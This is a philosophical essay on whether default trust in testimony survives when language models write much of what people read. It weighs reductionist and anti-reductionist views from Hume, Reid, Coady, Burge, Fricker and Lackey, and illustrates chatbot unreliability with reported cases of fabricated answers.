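# Default Trust in Testimony When Most Speakers May Be Machines

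## What testimony is and what it means to trust it by default

In philosophy, testimony is a statement that someone offers to another person as true, in speech or in writing, and that the hearer may believe on the speaker's word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells another something, so a passer-by giving directions testifies, as does a textbook writer or a witness in court. The epistemology of testimony is the branch of the theory of knowledge concerned with when and why people are justified in believing what others tell them. David Hume and Thomas Reid gave opposing answers in the eighteenth century. The modern debate takes its vocabulary from a 1973 paper by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady.

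For most of its history, the debate about testimony concerned human speakers. Language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it, now write some of what people read, and other AI systems read the web too. Should the habit of believing speakers, unless there is reason to doubt them, carry over to a world in which most speakers are machines? We can consider this philosophical question without measuring whether the world is already like that.

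Everyone relies on other people's word for much of what they know. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, gives examples of beliefs that feel like one's own but depend on others, including that the earth is round, that one thinks with one's brain, when one was born and who one's biological parents are. Scientists, too, take most theories and nearly all data from colleagues, and even in their own experiments they trust the labels on the chemicals. Jonathan Adler, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, quotes a similar list from Coady, which includes the circulation of the blood, the geography of the world and the laws of the land. Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony* that most philosophers on both sides of the debate accept that testimony is an important source of knowledge and disagree about how and when people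 learn from it.

The debt is a little smaller than such lists suggest, because a belief can begin with testimony and later stand on something else. In Adler's example, Mary tells him that Joan is in Arkansas, and then a postcard arrives from Joan in Arkansas. After that the belief depends much less on Mary. (It still depends on testimony to some extent, since Joan wrote the card, but the postmark is physical evidence.)

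Philosophers also disagree about the boundary of the concept. Nick Leonard sets out several rival definitions in the newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Coady required the speaker to be competent to state the truth on the matter. Peter Graham required only that the speaker intend the audience to believe the speaker is competent. Jennifer Lackey defined testimony separately for speakers and hearers. On her account, a speaker testifies by reasonably intending to convey information, and a hearer receives testimony whenever the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey it. The choice of definition matters for a page that no person wrote, because a definition based on the speaker's intentions may exclude the page, while Lackey's hearer-side definition may include it.

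### The default rule and its two escape clauses

An unsigned web page gives the time of the last ferry from an island. If the time is wrong, a traveller who believes it will pay for a night in a hotel. Another unsigned page gives the dose of a drug. If the dose is wrong, someone who believes it while caring for a sick relative may do serious harm. The traveller could check by walking to the harbour to read the timetable, and the carer could telephone a pharmacist.

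Default trust means accepting a statement unless there is a particular reason to doubt it. Adler's rule is that a hearer is right to accept what a speaker tells them under normal conditions, unless the hearer has a special reason to object. Accepting here means believing outright, not just leaning towards belief. Adler compares the rule to a computer that saves a file to the current drive unless the user names another. The hearer doesn't need a reason to accept the statement and has no duty to look for reasons to doubt it.

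Adler has in mind simple exchanges about the time, the weather, directions or a sports score. These things are easy to know, and hardly anyone has a motive to deceive others about them. To isolate what the speaker's word contributes, he also limits the case to a stranger making one short statement, with no second witness and no professional duty to be accurate. The ferry page comes close to this case, but the drug page does not, because we can't expect every stranger to know a dose.

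"Normal conditions" is the vaguer of the rule's two qualifications. It requires at least that the speaker be making a real assertion, so the rule doesn't cover jokes, fiction or irony. Adler leaves open whether it requires anything more, such as a serious conversation.

A "special reason to object" is one that speaker and hearer would both recognise as grounds for a challenge. For example, if a stranger directs a driver to a petrol station, the driver may object that he heard it had closed earlier in the year. Wild implausibility is also a special reason, as with a report of snow on Miami Beach. Merely having believed otherwise is not enough. If I think the man I am about to meet is called Fred and he introduces himself as Sam, I immediately change my mind.

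It is unclear which clause machine authorship would trigger. If a web full of machine-written text is no longer a normal condition, the rule stops applying to the whole web, including pages by honest human authors. If machine authorship counts instead as a special reason, the traveller needs a reason to suspect this particular page, and knowing that machines write many pages may not be enough. Bräuer (2018), in *Looking beyond Reductionism and Anti-Reductionism*, discusses a close parallel. Believing that the average person is in no position to recommend surgery can undermine an average person's recommendation. But believing that some doctors are competent to recommend it and others are not, Bräuer argues, counts neither for nor against a particular doctor. By the same reasoning, knowing that machine-written pages vary in quality would not affect the ferry page's credibility, but knowing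 that most of them are wrong would reduce it.

A reason of this kind is called a defeater because it cancels the justification a belief would otherwise have. The philosopher John Pollock, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes, distinguished two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, as when the board at the harbour shows an earlier last sailing. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion, as when the traveller notices that the page dates from last winter. The ferry may still leave at the stated time, but the page is no longer a reason to think so. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. In one of Bräuer's examples, a neighbour at table says it is 4.30, but my watch shows 3.30. Then I remember that the clocks have changed and I have not adjusted the watch.

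Some philosophers also use "defeater" for facts the believer is unaware of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates this with Alvin Goldman's case of Henry, who drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. He believes truly, and with good reason, that he sees a barn, yet most readers hesitate to say that he knows it. Adler gives a version with testimony, in which a visitor to Manhattan asks the way to the Brooklyn Botanic Garden and by luck picks the one stranger in an unreliable crowd who knows. Adler thinks there is a case for saying that the visitor does learn the way, since the stranger knows it. A reader who lands on the one accurate ferry page among many false ones is in a similar position. If we should judge that reader's case as we judge Henry's, the reader has a justified true belief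 that falls short of knowledge.

### Reductionism, anti-reductionism and checking

Reductionism is the view that belief in testimony is justified only by other evidence, from perception, memory or inference, that the speaker or the report is reliable. In Leonard's formulation, the hearer needs positive reasons that do not ultimately rest on more testimony, and must have no undefeated defeater. Philosophers usually trace the view to Hume.

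Reductionism has a global and a local form. Suppose a friend says he has a new puppy. A global reductionist justifies believing him with the general premise that people mostly say true things. A local reductionist requires a premise about this friend's reliability on this sort of subject, on this occasion. The local form fits the fact that a friend may be very reliable about his own taste in music but unreliable about politics.

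Anti-reductionism, which descends from Reid, is the view that testimony justifies belief in its own right, so long as nothing defeats it. Hearers have a presumptive right to believe what they are told, much as they have a right to believe their eyes. The view need not make hearers credulous, since some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, also require them to be alert to signs of trouble. Elizabeth Fricker, a local reductionist, requires hearers to monitor speakers for trustworthiness. Adler remarks that if monitoring only means being ready to notice such signs, the two camps differ little. A reductionist can also accept the default rule. Adler, whom Leonard lists among the reductionists, argues that what everyone already knows about how people talk can justify following it. Two travellers might therefore believe the ferry page equally readily and disagree only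 about what entitles them to believe it.

Reductionism does not require a listener to check every claim, where checking means gathering evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word. In the inference that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to reductionists, the listener reasons that the speaker, or people like the speaker, have generally been reliable about such things, so the speaker is probably reliable now and the claim is probably true. The listener can reason this way without checking the claim itself. Critics object that a lost visitor has no evidence about the stranger who gives directions. *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs* (Shogenji, 2006) gives the reductionist's reply that the visitor has long experience of other witnesses.

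"Move to reductionism" and "verify everything" are therefore different proposals, and the second takes far more effort. A reductionist traveller may believe the ferry page because similar pages have been right before, while one who verifies everything walks to the harbour every time. But a track record is evidence only if the present speaker resembles the past ones. If harbour staff wrote the pages that earned the traveller's trust and a language model writes the new ones, the old record is weaker evidence for the new page, and if the page is unsigned he may never notice the change.

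Whether a hearer may trust by default may also depend on the stakes. Bräuer contrasts a man on his way to a casual beer who asks a pedestrian the time with a surgeon who asks a colleague which operation to perform. The man may simply believe the answer. The surgeon, Bräuer argues, needs reasons to think the colleague competent, and "I had no reason not to believe him" would be a poor defence at a malpractice trial. Bräuer resists the reply that the surgeon may believe the colleague but should not yet act on the belief, because people defend their actions by defending the beliefs behind them. On this account, the presumptive right covers the ferry page but not the drug page.

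### Practice, justification and policy

Arguments about default trust often shift between the questions of what people actually do, what justifies an individual belief, and what policy a community should adopt, although each question needs its own kind of evidence.

Adler holds that hearers regularly just accept what they are told about simple matters, although he concedes that some may keep private reservations. Coady gives the example of calling the telephone company. An anonymous voice tells him that his bill is $165, and he believes it without considering whether the speaker is reliable. This is hard to dispute as a description of habit, but it does not show what justifies the belief. Stephen Schiffer, whom Adler quotes, points out that justification depends on the beliefs that sustain a conclusion, not on what someone consciously thinks while reaching it. Coady may have had plenty of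 background evidence about billing departments that he never stopped to consider.

Policy is a separate question, because a rule can serve a community well and still suit some of its members badly. A hospital might forbid staff to act on any unsigned dosage page, even when a nurse has excellent grounds for trusting one.

Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, studied the policy question with a mathematical model. Each researcher in a network collects data on one question, such as whether a certain pill works, and relies on neighbours for answers to the others. Under the least selective rule, which Mayo-Wilson names after Reid, researchers adopt the opinion of a neighbour picked at random. Other rules favour experts, or the neighbours closest to an expert. When no messages are misunderstood, the random rule eventually leads the whole network to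 the truth, and on hard problems it does so about as fast as the more selective rules that also succeed. When each message has a fixed chance of being misunderstood, no rule leads everyone to the truth permanently, and the random rule leaves the most false beliefs. The value of selectivity thus depends on how often messages are misunderstood. The model is generous, however, in assuming that experts always find the truth eventually and that nobody lies. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, continues the policy dispute in less formal terms by challenging the common claim that successful research must be built on trust.

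### What a machine author might change

A harbour clerk who writes down the time of the last ferry has normally looked at the timetable. A language model might have drawn on the current timetable, one that lapsed two years ago, or the general pattern of ferry times, and its sentence could look the same in all three cases. Fred Dretske argued that nobody can learn something from a speaker who would have said it whether or not it was true. But speakers may not need to know something themselves for others to learn it from them. Lackey imagines a creationist teacher who faithfully teaches evolution from the textbook without believing it, and whose pupils still seem to learn it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows that a testifier could be a reliable robot. If that is right, a machine's statement of a drug dose could be good testimony provided something ties it to a sound pharmacological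 source, but a carer reading an unsigned page cannot see whether anything does.

Machine speakers also weaken the usual grounds for assuming sincerity. When a stranger gives directions, the best explanation is usually that he believes them and wants to help, since he gains nothing by lying. A language model can produce a false sailing time without anyone having meant to deceive, so the lack of a motive to lie is much less reassuring than it is with the stranger.

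People who misinform others expect to be held responsible. They apologise or make excuses, and they lose trust if they do it often. An unsigned page weakens that pressure whoever wrote it, and if a machine wrote it, there may never have been anyone who took responsibility for the particular sentence. This is a nuisance for someone checking a ferry time, but someone checking a drug dose lacks one of the main reasons for believing a pharmacist, who could lose their reputation and licence by getting it wrong.

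The last change concerns agreement between speakers. Agreement between reports counts as extra evidence only when the reports are independent, meaning that their errors do not share a cause. People misjudged independence long before language models existed. Adler recounts the rumour that Eskimos had twenty-four words for snow, which spread partly because people assumed that many separate sources supported it. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum exposed it as a hoax in 1989. A carer who finds the same dose on three pages will naturally feel safer. But if one model wrote all three pages, or three models learned from the same faulty page, the second and third add little or nothing to the first, and the carer still needs to telephone the pharmacist.

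## The case for keeping default trust

Anti-reductionists base their case mainly on human instinct, the conditions under which a language can exist, and the nature of reason. Nearly all of them had human speakers in mind. The main exception is Tyler Burge, who extended his argument to computers in 1998. Whether the older arguments apply to machines depends on whether they require a speaker who believes what is said, or only a process that tends to produce truths.

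### Two instincts that fit together

Thomas Reid argues in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), which *The Philosophy of Reid* reprints in part, that human nature contains two principles that "tally with each other". The principle of veracity is a propensity to speak the truth and use words to convey what one really thinks. The principle of credulity is a disposition to trust other people's truthfulness and believe what they say. Children have this disposition without limit until they encounter deceit, and adults keep much of it.

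Reid defends veracity by arguing that lying always needs a motive and telling the truth does not. He compares telling the truth to eating, which people would do from appetite even if it served no purpose, and lying to taking medicine, which people do only for some further end. He says that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for each lie. He also argues that morality and prudence can't be the only reasons people are truthful, since children tell the truth before they can understand either. Few parents would agree that children do so "invariably", as Reid claims, and his hundred-to-one ratio is only an impression. But Adler argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people easily overestimate how common falsehood is, because they expect correct statements and hardly notice them, while they notice and remember false ones.

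Reid argues for credulity by supposing that nature had left hearers evenly balanced between belief and disbelief, in a passage quoted in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016). Nobody would then believe a statement before examining it, most people would be unable to find reasons to believe even a thousandth of what they heard, and children could learn nothing. Reid adds that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow with them, but if it is a gift of nature, it should be strongest in childhood and experience should restrain it.

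An innate habit can still be a bad one, so Reid needs veracity to make credulity a good guide. Because people naturally say what they think, their words are signs of their thoughts. Lies break that connection, but Reid says they are comparatively few and so only weaken the authority of testimony.

A machine speaker separates Reid's two principles. Someone who reads an unsigned ferry page still has the instinct to believe it, but a language model has no inborn impulse to say what it thinks. It was trained on text by people who mostly did have that impulse, so some of their truthfulness may reach the page indirectly. Reid could accept testimony from a model that believes nothing, because he compares human testimony with the "testimony of Nature given by the senses", and sensations are reliable signs although they believe nothing. But he does require a real connection between the sign and what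 it signifies. With human speakers, experience teaches us which words go with which thoughts, and instinct makes us confident that people will keep using them that way. With a machine, that confidence would also have to come from experience, and a reader who trusts for that reason is close to being a reductionist.

### What a shared language requires

C. A. J. Coady argues for default trust without appealing to instinct. Reductionists in Hume's tradition say people have learned from observation that reports usually match the facts. In *Testimony and Observation* (1973), Coady replies that if this is a discovery, it could have turned out otherwise. He imagines a community of Martians whose reports do not match the facts. Investigators would try to learn the Martian language by matching sounds to circumstances. But if Martians make their sound for "tree" when there is no tree, neither the investigators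 nor Martian children could learn what it means. Coady concludes that a community cannot have a public language of reports and also find that those reports are generally false.

The philosopher Donald Davidson reached a similar view from the theory of interpretation. As O'Brien explains in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, Davidson held that nobody can interpret another person without assuming that most of her beliefs are true. However, a person whose beliefs are mostly true can still lie.

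Coady's argument is most convincing for the simple talk from which people learn what words mean, such as talk about trees, rain and bread. Once the words have their meanings, speakers can use them to say any number of false things about less familiar subjects. Default trust also needs something near the claim that most reports are true, which is much stronger than the claim that reports cannot all be false.

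Language models make this gap much wider, because they use a language whose words already had meanings. A program could print a false sailing time on every page of the web, and English readers would still understand it. Coady's argument therefore sets no minimum accuracy for machine-written text. It might set one if people came to learn most of their words from machines, but even then a word that machines persistently misused might change its meaning.

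David Lewis, in *Languages and Language* (1975), described a language as something a population uses by convention. A convention, for Lewis, is a regularity, such as driving on the left, that people keep to because they expect others to, although a different regularity would have served as well. People who share a language have a convention of truthfulness and trust in it, which means that they try not to utter sentences that are false in the language and tend to believe the sentences others utter. Each habit gives people a reason for the other. A harbour clerk who wants passengers to arrive on time has a reason to state the right time, because passengers will believe it, and passengers have a reason to believe it because clerks generally state the right time.

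Lewis's account explains what it is for a population to speak a language, not when a belief is justified, and both reductionists and anti-reductionists can use it. Anti-reductionists can say that anyone who speaks a language already takes part in a practice of trust. Adler includes the same norm of truthfulness in the background evidence hearers have for believing strangers. He also infers that defection from the norm "can only come in small doses", because a liar depends on the trust that widespread lying would destroy.

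That limit works only on speakers who have something to lose. Adler compares conversation to a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or cheat. In computer simulations of such games, a strategy called tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, scored better overall than its rivals. But a traveller who misses the boat after trusting an unsigned page doesn't know whom to retaliate against. A company that sells a chatbot under its own name can lose customers who catch it in repeated errors. Lewis's account therefore supports trusting a named machine more than it supports trusting an anonymous page.

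A language model probably doesn't take part in the convention at all. Being truthful in Lewis's sense means trying to say only what is true, and a convention requires expectations about what others will do. If models have no such aims or expectations, they only benefit from a convention that people maintain. People could keep trusting one another without trusting machines, but only if they could tell which sentences came from machines.

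### From intelligible words to a rational source

Tyler Burge tried to justify default trust without relying on any facts about human society. *Content Preservation* (1993) defends his Acceptance Principle, under which a person is entitled to accept a statement that they understand and that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. An entitlement, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains, is a warrant that the believer need not be able to explain or even recognise. A small child may rely on her eyes without a theory of eyesight, and Burge thinks she may rely on what her parents tell her in the same way.

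Burge intends the principle as a starting point for reason. He concedes, "with some hyperbole", that one might wonder whether it could be the last word for anyone over eleven.

The argument for the principle goes from the words to their source, and from the source to the truth:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because only a being with beliefs, intentions and reasons can express a thought.
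2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because reasons are guides to truth and a rational being forms its beliefs by using them.
3. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth.

The word "sign" allows for exceptions at each step. The obvious objection is that rational people sometimes have good reasons to lie. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth to others, regardless of anyone's private interests. Lying may be sensible, all things considered, but it brings this function into conflict with another function of reason. A hearer may presume that a speaker isn't lying unless there is a special reason to suspect it.

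Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but rejects this argument for it. He points out that a thing can have a function and still usually fail to perform it. The mechanism that makes a rabbit flee may give mostly false alarms, yet still work well enough to keep rabbits alive. So even if reason has the function of telling others the truth, it does not follow that rational speakers usually do. Graham also doubts that reason has this function. Two rival scientists who see the same result have the same reason to believe it, even if one of them will lose a prize. But they may not have the same reason to report it, because speaking is an action, and people choose their actions partly in light of their interests.

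His remaining doubt is about what speakers know. Communication, like memory, can preserve a belief but cannot make a false one true. People learn much of what they report through perception, and Burge himself gave up the view that perception is necessarily reliable in normal conditions. Burge also abandoned his early claim that testimony can give knowledge with no contribution from the senses, since a hearer has to perceive the words, but he kept the Acceptance Principle.

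Burge's argument does not require a human speaker. Graham notes that it would apply equally to "a Martian or an intelligent blob", so it would cover a language model that really did form beliefs and use reasons. If models do neither, the argument fails at its first step, because intelligible sentences can then lack an immediate rational source. A defender might reply that the rational source is the people who wrote the training text, whose use of words gave the model's sentences their meaning. But Burge also relies on the idea that a rational person would not make an assertion on a matter beyond their competence, and those people may never have considered the claim the model is making, such as that the last ferry leaves at 9.40 tonight.

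According to Anna-Sara Malmgren's *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), Burge's case rests on two default entitlements, to rely on one's own understanding of the words and to rely on the rationality of their source. A reader of machine-written text keeps the first entitlement, but the second is in doubt.

### Computers as resources for reason

Burge's theory also covers what he calls resources for reason, which need not be speakers. Memory is one such resource, so a mathematician who remembers proving a lemma yesterday can use it without first testing whether memory is reliable.

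In *Computer Proof, A Priori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Burge applied this idea to the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977 that used a computer to check 1,834 cases, too many to verify by hand. Some philosophers concluded that belief in the theorem rested on the empirical premise that carefully written programs reliably print truths. Burge argued instead that mathematicians who read the printout rely on the reasoning the computer carried out for them, just as they rely on reasoning they remember. He held that they may accept the result unless they have grounds to think the machine malfunctioned, whether or not the computer believes the theorem.

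Philosophers who agree with Burge about this program have argued that the entitlement does not extend to language models. Appel and Haken understood their program's method. They could in principle have said at any moment which map it was examining and how, and it did what they would have done, only faster. The engineers who train a neural network understand the training procedure, but they generally cannot say what steps the finished network takes to reach a particular answer. Its users therefore cannot treat the answer as their own reasoning carried out by a machine. They can cite the network's good record, but that is the kind of evidence reductionists ask for.

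In mathematics, a model can get round the problem by writing its proof in a formal language, so that a separate program can check every step. People understand how the checker works, and the reader can rely on it even if the proof is too long for any human to read. Claims about ferry times and drug doses don't come with such proofs. Still, Burge's reasoning seems to favour a simple program that copies tonight's sailing time from the harbour's database, by steps people understand, over a model that composes the same sentence in a way nobody can trace.

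What people already do gives some support for a broader entitlement. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that in many domains people treat AI outputs as testimony: they assess them for truth, challenge them, accept corrections from them and cite them. This matters because Burge thought that reflecting on practice was among the best grounds for accepting his principle. But the support is weaker than he had for trust between people, because children need to believe adults, but not chatbots, to learn to speak.

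### Whether a crowd of machines cancels the default

Anti-reductionists do not agree on what would happen to default trust if most web pages came from language models, and their theories imply different answers.

Burge's theory is the most permissive. It requires the habit of believing what others say to be reliable in normal conditions. Graham interprets these as the conditions that explain how people acquired the habit, through human evolution and individual learning, and they need not be common. Hearers may presume that conditions are normal until they have reason to think otherwise. Until then, they remain entitled to their beliefs even if everyone around them is a habitual liar. A traveller who has never heard of language models may therefore believe the ferry page, however many pages are false. Other philosophers who base justification on reliability consider the believer's actual conditions.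 On their view, the traveller loses his justification once false pages are common enough, even if he does not know about them.

The forgiving answer protects the traveller from criticism but does not help him catch the boat. It also stops applying once he learns that conditions are abnormal, and it is unclear what he would have to learn to know this. Machines played no part in the evolution of speech, but that may not make them abnormal, since print and the telephone played no part either and people learn much of their language with the help of both. A girl who grows up talking to chatbots might form her habits of belief in conditions that include machines. Reading the same page could then count as normal conditions for her but not for her father. Burge says little about what normal conditions are, so his theory does not settle the case.

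A different traveller does know that machines write most pages. If his entitlement depends on Burge's step from intelligible words to a rational source, this knowledge seems to be an undercutting defeater, since he can no longer assume that such a source produced the words. It would be a defeater even if machines were more accurate than people. He could recover his trust by learning how accurate machines are, but he would then be trusting on evidence, as a reductionist would.

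If default trust depends on reliability instead, the share of machine speakers matters only if it changes the share of statements that are true. In an invented example, people write a fifth of all pages and get 90 per cent of their statements right. If machines write the rest and get 95 per cent right, then 94 per cent of all statements are true, assuming pages of equal length, and the traveller has less reason to doubt a random page than before the machines arrived. If machines get only 60 per cent right, the overall figure is 66 per cent. That might still be enough for a guess about a ferry, but not for deciding to give a relative a drug.

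The reliability version gives the more sensible result, because on Burge's argument the traveller should stop trusting pages that had become more accurate. But most readers will know that machines write a great deal and have no clear idea how often the machines are wrong. Under a strict default rule, an unanswered question is not yet a reason to doubt. If a serious open question about a source does count as a reason to doubt, default trust in unsigned pages lapses for nearly everyone who follows the news.

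### Default trust and gullibility

Elizabeth Fricker argues that anti-reductionism licenses gullibility, because a hearer who needs no evidence of a speaker's reliability has no need to assess the speaker. Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, reply that a hearer can trust by default while constantly monitoring for signs of trouble. A hearer who monitors does not check the claim elsewhere, and may not consciously think about the speaker at all, but would notice if the speaker hesitated, contradicted himself or had something to sell. The hearer must be disposed to notice such signs, but needs no positive evidence that the speaker is reliable. Similarly, people normally believe what they see without testing their eyes, and become more careful when they notice fog.

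*Refining Reid's principle of credulity*, by Antoni Diller, describes how default trust could develop. People behave as if they followed the rule "Accept others' assertions", and as they grow up they learn which features of a statement or speaker should make them override it. These features vary from person to person. An adult who has read a lot of machine-written text could add new ones without giving up the rule.

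Some philosophers think that if reliability is all that matters, monitoring is unnecessary, because social norms already make most speakers honest and a hearer who believes everyone will mostly be right. This argument is much weaker if machines are the main speakers and are often wrong, since the norms that keep people honest do not affect machines in the same way. Hearers would then have many more errors to catch, and the signs they have learned to look for, such as hesitation, come from human speakers. A model can state a ferry's departure time without hesitating even when it has no information about the schedule. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge to them.

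Some signs that a statement may be wrong do not depend on who is speaking. The ferry page may carry last winter's date, or another page may give a different time. Wild implausibility is another such sign, but how easily hearers notice it depends on how much they know. A carer with no medical training would notice if the dose on a page were a whole bottle of tablets, but probably not if it were twice the correct amount.

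## The case for asking for evidence first

Reductionists ask what evidence a hearer has besides the speaker's word. When the speaker is human, the hearer can usually draw on a lifetime's experience of people. A reader of machine-written text may have much less to draw on.

### Hume and the record of past reports

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, Hume treats testimony as one more case of learning from experience. People learn that fire burns wood by repeatedly seeing it happen, not by pure reasoning, and Hume sees no reason to make an exception for what witnesses say. He thinks people trust reports because they have observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses".

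Trust should therefore come in degrees. A hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other justify only a hesitant expectation, while a hundred against one justify a good deal of confidence. Hume says a hearer should be suspicious when, for example, witnesses contradict one another, have an interest in the matter, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently. He also considers how unlikely the event is. If someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, he asks whether it would be a greater miracle for the event to have happened or for the report to be false, and he rejects the greater miracle.

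Hume also explains why testimony has had a good record. People remember things fairly well, are usually inclined to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught in a lie. He writes that if experience had not revealed these qualities in human nature, we should "never repose the least confidence in human testimony", whereas Reid thought hearers could rely on people's natural truthfulness without having noticed it.

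### Fricker's assessment of the particular speaker

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, rejects global reductionists' attempt to show that testimony in general is reliable. She considers it hopeless because everyone learned their language and most of their picture of the world by simply trusting others, and unnecessary because a hearer only needs reason to trust a particular speaker about a particular statement. For example, someone who is notoriously inaccurate can still be right about what she had for breakfast.

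One argument for default trust is that people gain knowledge from testimony but generally cannot confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to presume it. Fricker rejects the claim that they generally cannot confirm it. On her definition, a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if she is sincere, meaning that she believes what she says, and competent, meaning that the statement would be true if she sincerely asserted it on this occasion. Hearers can often find evidence of both by making some sense of the speaker as a person, including what she wants and what she has been in a position to see.

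This takes less work than it sounds, since Fricker doesn't expect anyone to investigate a stranger before asking the time. The hearer monitors the speaker, mostly without being aware of it, and may be able to say afterwards only that "she seemed perfectly normal". According to Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, psychological research implies that such monitoring works no better than blind trust. For Fricker, an alert hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere unless there are signs of deceit. The hearer may assume competence only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names or what is in front of them. On other subjects, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

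Fricker thinks both defaults are legitimate only in a community where nearly all apparently sincere statements are sincere and people are nearly always right about everyday things. A language could survive in a community that didn't meet these conditions, but people there would gain knowledge from each other's words much less easily.

### Lackey's two requirements

Jennifer Lackey thinks each side is half right. In *on testimony*, an interview with Marshall, she argues that the speaker's testimony must be reliable and that the hearer must also have positive reasons to accept it.

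Lackey supports the first requirement with a story about birds. A friend who is an excellent source on many subjects assures you that a certain woman is an expert on wild birds, and the woman tells you that albatrosses have the largest wingspan. But your friend has made a rare mistake. The woman knows little about birds, and her belief about albatrosses is true but comes from wishful thinking. You had very good reasons to trust her, but Lackey denies that your belief is justified, because the woman's statement had no proper connection to the truth. Similarly, a search engine that nearly always ranks good pages first might one day put a page of lucky guesses at the top.

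The second requirement comes from a story about an alien who drops what looks like a diary in English. The person who picks it up reads in the first sentence that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the alien's planet. This is true, and the diary is reliable, but she knows nothing about alien psychology or alien diaries. For all she knows, aliens routinely deceive strangers, use the word "not" to affirm things, or write science fiction in this form. Lackey concludes that she should withhold belief.

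An unsigned ferry page is less mysterious than the diary. Lackey says that hearers can draw on their experience of contexts, kinds of report and kinds of speaker. For example, people trust an astronomy lecture more than an astrology lecture, a stranger's account of dinner more than his account of a UFO, and an accountant on taxes more than a politician on a rival's character. The traveller knows that timetables are usually meant seriously and that sailing times are easy to get right, but he knows nothing about the speaker.

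### Why the human record may not carry over

Hume's and Fricker's premises can be combined into an argument against extending to machines the trust that people have in one another:

1. A report deserves trust to the extent that experience, or an understanding of its source, gives reason to expect reports of that kind to be true.
2. Most of the testimony that people have been able to compare with the facts came from other people.
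3. Human reports have mostly been true because people remember what they have seen, tend to say what they think, and risk their reputation or punishment if they lie. A long, detailed falsehood also takes effort to write.
4. These causes are absent or weaker when a language model produces the report.
5. The human record therefore gives little reason to expect the model's report to be true, and a reader needs other evidence.

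A ferry page with fares, a note about Sundays and directions to the car park used to be a sign that someone had put effort into it, since few people would invent all that for no reason. A model can now write such a page in seconds, whether or not the ferry exists.

The argument shows only that the old record isn't evidence for or against the reliability of machines. Hume discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The reports were unlike anything in the prince's experience, though they didn't contradict it, and Hume says he "reasoned justly" even though the reports were true. A reader who demands evidence from every new kind of source will sometimes make the same mistake.

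Fricker holds that predictions based on understanding a speaker should override the mere continuation of a pattern. This answers the objection that thousands of accurate timetables are good evidence for the next one, whoever wrote it. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected food from the person who had always fed it, until that person killed it. A chicken that understood why it was being fed would have known more than one that knew only that it had always been fed. Similarly, a reader who knows why human timetables were accurate can see that the pattern might end when people stop writing them.

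But this reply can also count in favour of machines. If a reader knows that a program copies its sailing times from the harbour's database, he has a reason to trust the program even without a long record. Someone who has used one chatbot daily for years also has a record of its accuracy, at least on subjects where she found out whether it was right. The argument is therefore strongest against unsigned pages, because their readers cannot tell whose record to consult.

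### Magnus on judging a chatbot

Without a record, a reader might try the methods people use with other unfamiliar sources. Magnus examines five of these methods and argues that each is at least somewhat less effective with chatbots.

One method is to rely on authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority, because it models how people talk and has no independent connection to what they are talking about. He considers a possible counterexample, in which researchers trained a model only on records of Othello games and found strong evidence that it represented the board internally. Magnus replies that a general chatbot could still go wrong, because whatever it represents about the board is mixed up with everything else in its training text, including discussions of Shakespeare's play. This is the least convincing part of his case. He himself believes an online shop's website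 when it lists a product as out of stock, though the website has no concern for truth either. The website only needs a link to the stock records, and developers can give a chatbot a similar link.

His point about style is stronger. People who can write like physicists have usually learned some physics, so their fluency is some evidence of knowledge. A model's fluency is much weaker evidence, because its prose can sound just as expert when it is wrong.

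Readers can use plausibility only to rule answers out. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers, it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see from the name that this is wrong. But when an answer sounds plausible, the reader cannot tell whether it is a guess, because the chatbot does not reliably mark its guesses.

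Magnus used the same thesis to test calibration, which means asking a source about things one already knows and trusting it about the rest if it answers well. This works with people because it would be a coincidence if a person's knowledge ran out exactly where the listener's did. When Magnus began a conversation by asking about the thesis, ChatGPT answered that it had no information. But if he first asked about a related, much-discussed argument, ChatGPT could answer that question well and then write several often terrible paragraphs about the thesis.

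The remaining method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on, which adds little if they are all chatbots. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the answer that they were in legal databases, which ChatGPT could not search.

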